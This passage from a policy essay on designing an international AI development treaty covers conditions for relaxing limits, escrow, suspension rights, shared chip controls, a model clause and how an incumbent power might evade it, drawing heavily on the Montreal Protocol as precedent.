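A treaty could also loosen a limit once the world meets some test of safety. Finke looked for precedents in eight cases: the first START treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the nuclear ban treaty, the treaty limiting missile defences, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement, and the ozone agreements (counted as one case). None has criteria for ending the whole agreement, and their exit clauses mostly deal with a member that wants to leave early.

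Finke proposes four tests for a relaxation condition:

- **Accuracy:** whether it tracks the real danger, even when people with money at stake try to game it.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that it has been met.
- **Sovereignty:** whether a government keeps a plausible way out if its own judgement changes.
- **Precedent:** whether earlier treaties have used something like it successfully.

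He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He then grades seven options.

| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Low to medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
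| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The most accurate option, progress in safety, is hard to turn into a clear test. A council of experts could estimate the risk of catastrophe, but a government more worried about unemployment might reject its answer. The council could instead work from a list of technical problems that researchers must solve first. Finke also considers a test in which paid attackers try to make a system produce harmful output. In one trial, attackers spent about 3,000 hours and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people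 did so within five days. Whoever sets the test's length and chooses who may take part has a good deal of control over the result.

Other options are open to sabotage. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an AI incident on purpose. If relaxing the limits required a global AI project that included a particular country, that country could keep everyone restricted by refusing to join.

Finke therefore recommends a fixed five-year period, during which the members would set up a new organisation to propose the conditions. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events on four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre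 has been built.

This is modeled on the ozone agreements, in which governments first promised to study the problem and agreed on binding cuts two years later. But Finke reverses that order because AI moves too fast to wait. The limits would apply from the beginning, and the members would work out how to relax them afterwards.

Five years is a real deadline, and the new organisation would be a more independent judge than an incumbent. But it could only propose conditions, which the members would have to accept. Finke wants this to protect members from conditions that are too strict or too lax. However, an incumbent eager to resume development could reject every proposal, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to end. He suggests that the consent of a chosen subset of members could be enough. If that subset were the United States and China, other countries would be in the same position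 as the non-nuclear states in 1967, when two governments settled most of the text.

### Delivery at signature, and escrow

An incumbent cannot break a promise it has already carried out, and it can deliver some benefits on the day an agreement begins, including money, chips, training and copies of existing models. A data centre in Nairobi full of working chips would still be there after an American election, although the supplier could stop sending spare parts and software updates.

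Early delivery creates the opposite problem, because Kenya could take the chips and then ignore the limits. Escrow deals with both risks by having a third party hold the benefit and release it in stages as each side performs. For example, the incumbents could deposit $10 billion, and the third party would pay $1 billion a year from it to countries that inspectors found in compliance. If the incumbents missed a promised delivery, the third party would pay out the rest at once. In the earlier example of an impatient government that would gain 60 by cheating and lose only 40 in future co-operation, a deposit of more than 20 would change its decision.

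The IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan applies a similar idea on a small scale. The agency owns the uranium, so a supplier in a dispute with a customer cannot withhold it.

Money is easier to hold in escrow than technology. A model in a vault goes out of date within months, so the incumbent would have to keep replacing it and could break its promise each time. The model could also be stolen. Money keeps its value better, but it has to be held in some country's financial system, and that country's government can stop the owner from using it. Western governments did this in 2022, when they froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after the invasion of Ukraine. Restricted countries would therefore not want the whole deposit held in New York.

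### A right to suspend one's own duties

When a party seriously violates a treaty, existing treaty law lets a state that the breach specially affects suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. The other parties can suspend it more widely if they all agree. These rules suit a trade agreement, in which one country can raise tariffs on another.

Threats to suspend compliance suit the NPT badly. They are hard to believe because carrying them out would mainly harm countries other than the one being pressured. If Brazil suspended its promise not to build nuclear weapons because the United States had not disarmed, Argentina would have the most to fear. A country that resumed dangerous AI training in protest would likewise endanger its neighbours, and perhaps itself.

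A better clause would let restricted countries suspend duties that the incumbent values but that do not affect safety. They might stop enforcing its companies' AI patents, withdraw tax exemptions for its data centres or restrict mineral exports to its chip makers. The training limits and inspections would stay in force. The clause would work only if the restricted countries had taken on such duties, and some have little to offer. It would work better if they could act together, since an incumbent could ignore Malawi alone but not fifty countries that closed their markets at the same time.

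### The Montreal Protocol: a promise largely kept

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 contains many of these terms, and it has worked. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Rich countries had produced and used most of these chemicals, in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosols and foams. Developing countries were only beginning to use and produce them, and had good reason to suspect that rich countries were trying to deny them benefits they had already enjoyed themselves.

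The Montreal Protocol reversed the NPT's order by requiring rich countries to start cutting first. Under *Article 5*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that services the treaty, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person each year could delay its cuts for ten years. Its use could grow during the delay, up to that ceiling.

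Developing countries also wanted help with the cost. China and India stayed out until a meeting in London in 1990 created the Multilateral Fund. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* commits the members to a mechanism that meets "all agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying. Richer members pay according to the scale the UN uses to divide its own budget, and the money must be additional to other aid. If the members cannot reach consensus on funding, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including majorities of both the developing countries and the others, so neither group can impose a budget on the other.

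According to the Multilateral Fund, members adopted a budget of $160 million for 1991 to 1993. From 1994 to 2023 the budget for each three-year period was between $450 million and $573 million, and for 2024 to 2026 it reached $965 million. These budgets can include money carried over from earlier periods, so their sum would overstate what donors paid.

The most useful clause for an AI bargain is in Article 5, which states that developing countries' compliance "will depend upon the effective implementation" of financial co-operation and technology transfer. A 1990 draft in United Nations records had "be subject to" as an alternative to "depend upon". The alternative would have made it easier to argue that an unpaid country had no duty to comply.

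A developing country cannot suspend its obligations on its own. If it has taken "all practicable steps" but cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived, it may notify the secretariat, and the members consider the case at their next meeting. Until then, nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against it. The members decide what to do under the same double-majority rule, so the donors cannot condemn the country without the support of other developing countries.

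The schedules are just as specific. Developing countries had to freeze their use of HCFCs, a later group of chemicals, in 2013 and cut it by 10 per cent by 2015, 35 per cent by 2020 and 67.5 per cent by 2025. They must end it by 2030, apart from a small allowance, mostly for servicing old equipment. Members can also face penalties. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) recounts that in November 2025 the members suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs with other parties, the first time they had taken such a step.

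The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. No country has withdrawn from the Montreal Protocol. In 2016 the parties extended it to HFCs, replacement chemicals that warm the climate. Almost all parties have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Donors and recipients have still argued over money. In an undated declaration among the Ozone Secretariat's documents, governments urged donors to pay what they had pledged and objected to new restrictions on the fund. Members had a similar dispute at the November 2026 meeting in Kigali. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need for 2027 to 2029 at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The members agreed on $695 million, only $360 million of it new. In July the United States had called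 the panel's scenarios "maximalist", and New Zealand had complained that overestimates left large sums unspent. The donors have a reasonable point, since $335 million was carried over. But the agreed amount is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate, so even a treaty with an explicit funding duty leaves donors room to decide how much they owe.

### Why ozone was easier than disarmament

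Cost explains much of the difference. The fund's largest budget is about $320 million a year from all donors, roughly a third of one per cent of what the United States alone plans to spend each year on its nuclear forces. Industry found substitutes for the chemicals more cheaply than many had predicted, and some companies that made the old chemicals could sell the new ones. There was also less at stake for governments, since none thought its survival depended on the chemicals.

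Developing countries also had leverage. Hundreds of millions of Chinese and Indian households could have undone the rich countries' cuts by buying refrigerators that used the old chemicals. Donors were paying to protect their own citizens from skin cancer as well as to help other countries. Under the NPT, the nuclear powers got the restraint they wanted from other states whether or not they disarmed.

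An AI bargain would resemble the ozone treaty if the incumbents feared that uncontrolled AI development anywhere could harm them, because they would then have their own reason to pay for compliance. The cost would be much harder to work out, though. An engineer can estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but nobody can confidently estimate what Vietnam loses by not training a frontier model. An AI fund would therefore do better to promise a fixed sum or a fixed share of computing power than compensation for lost opportunities.

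### Shared control of chips

All the terms so far rely on governments or courts to act after a breach. Some researchers hope the hardware could handle part of the enforcement. In the arrangement Finke mentions, the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. The chips would need regular permission from several governments for restricted work such as large training runs. If an incumbent broke its promise, the others could withhold permission and its development would stop.

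This would give restricted countries leverage without their having to build it through trade or diplomacy. The amount would depend on how many keys were needed to stop the chips. If any one of ten governments could stop them, each would have a powerful threat, but could also blackmail the others or be bribed. If six were needed, an incumbent with five reliable allies among the ten would be safe from a shutdown.

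Shared keys are also better at stopping an incumbent than at making it share. Kenya could help halt a training run in Texas, but it could not use a key to obtain the model. An incumbent might accept the halt, or secretly make chips without the lock. Older chips have no such lock.

The technology is not ready for this role, and Finke assumes that signatories will not have it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats tamper-resistant controls on chips as something its coalition would still have to develop. Until then, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. The paper favours on-chip controls partly because they would allow more safe uses with fewer inspections, which would matter to countries that want AI for ordinary purposes. But a country asked to accept limits now should treat shared keys only as a possible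 later addition.

### Article VI rewritten for AI

If negotiators copied Article VI, the incumbents would undertake to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures to share frontier AI. A clause that filled the gaps might look like this (the figures are illustrative).

> 1. Once this agreement enters into force, no party shall allow a training run above the limit in Annex A.
> 2. By 31 December of each year from 2028, the frontier parties shall provide the other parties with computing power equal to 5 per cent of all AI computing power on the frontier parties' territory, and shall charge only the cost of running it.
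> 3. On 1 January 2032 the limit shall rise to the level in Annex B, unless two thirds of all parties, including a majority of the other parties, vote to keep it for up to two years. They may renew this extension by the same vote.
> 4. The Inspectorate shall measure each party's performance and publish the results by 1 March.
> 5. Any party may bring a complaint to five judges, whom the parties shall appoint before this agreement enters into force. The judges shall rule within 90 days, and no party may veto the ruling.
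> 6. If the judges find a shortfall, the custodian shall pay the other parties twice its value from the frontier parties' deposit. The other parties may also suspend their trade duties in Annex C until the frontier parties make up the shortfall.

The limit also binds the incumbents, so they lose something while it lasts. They must deliver computing power every year, which lets other countries notice a default after one year instead of twenty-five. The restricted countries have a decisive say over whether the limit continues, but they cannot suspend it as a punishment. The clause still has the main danger of automatic expiry, since countries voting in anger in 2031 could release everyone from a limit that was still needed.

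### How an unwilling incumbent could evade the clause

An incumbent that regretted signing would probably start by exploiting the definitions. It could supply its oldest chips, which count towards the 5 per cent but take far more electricity to do the same work. It could move data centres to a friendly country outside the agreement, or classify them as military and refuse to report them. If progress came to depend more on better algorithms than on chips, it could deliver all the computing power it owed and keep its better algorithms to itself. Negotiators can write tighter definitions, but only against the evasions they foresee.

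The inspectors and judges would also be vulnerable. An incumbent that pays much of the inspectorate's budget can delay its contribution, and it can cite security reasons to refuse inspectors visas. It can also block the appointment of judges. The United States did this to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear new cases, even though the WTO's rules on appeals had not changed. The model clause requires the parties to appoint judges before the agreement begins, but judges retire, so it would also need a way to replace them without the incumbent's consent. An incumbent could also narrow its acceptance of a court's jurisdiction, as Britain did after the Marshall Islands case.

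Before 2032, an American administration could win a majority for keeping the limit by offering chips, loans or military help to enough restricted countries. The United Arab Emirates negotiated its own chip deal, which suggests that some governments would benefit from such offers. The countries left without a deal would remain restricted, even though the vote had followed the rules.

An incumbent may treat a penalty as the price of keeping its advantage. If sharing computing power would cost it $20 billion in lost advantage and the fine for not sharing were $10 billion, it might pay the fine every year and consider the matter settled. A larger deposit would help, but the incumbent would have to agree to post it.

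Finally, the incumbent could leave the agreement. The United States legally left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Negotiators could require a year's notice, with inspections continuing throughout, and make a departing member forfeit its deposit. But an incumbent would accept losing its deposit if it expected to need no partners after its next breakthrough.

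Even so, negotiators can learn from asking for these terms, because an incumbent that intends to share has less reason to refuse a deposit or an outside judge than one that does not. An incumbent may have honest objections to a particular amount or court, but if it rejects every version, other governments have a warning before they give anything up. The superpowers gave such a warning in 1967, when they would not promise even to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance", but most governments still signed the treaty.
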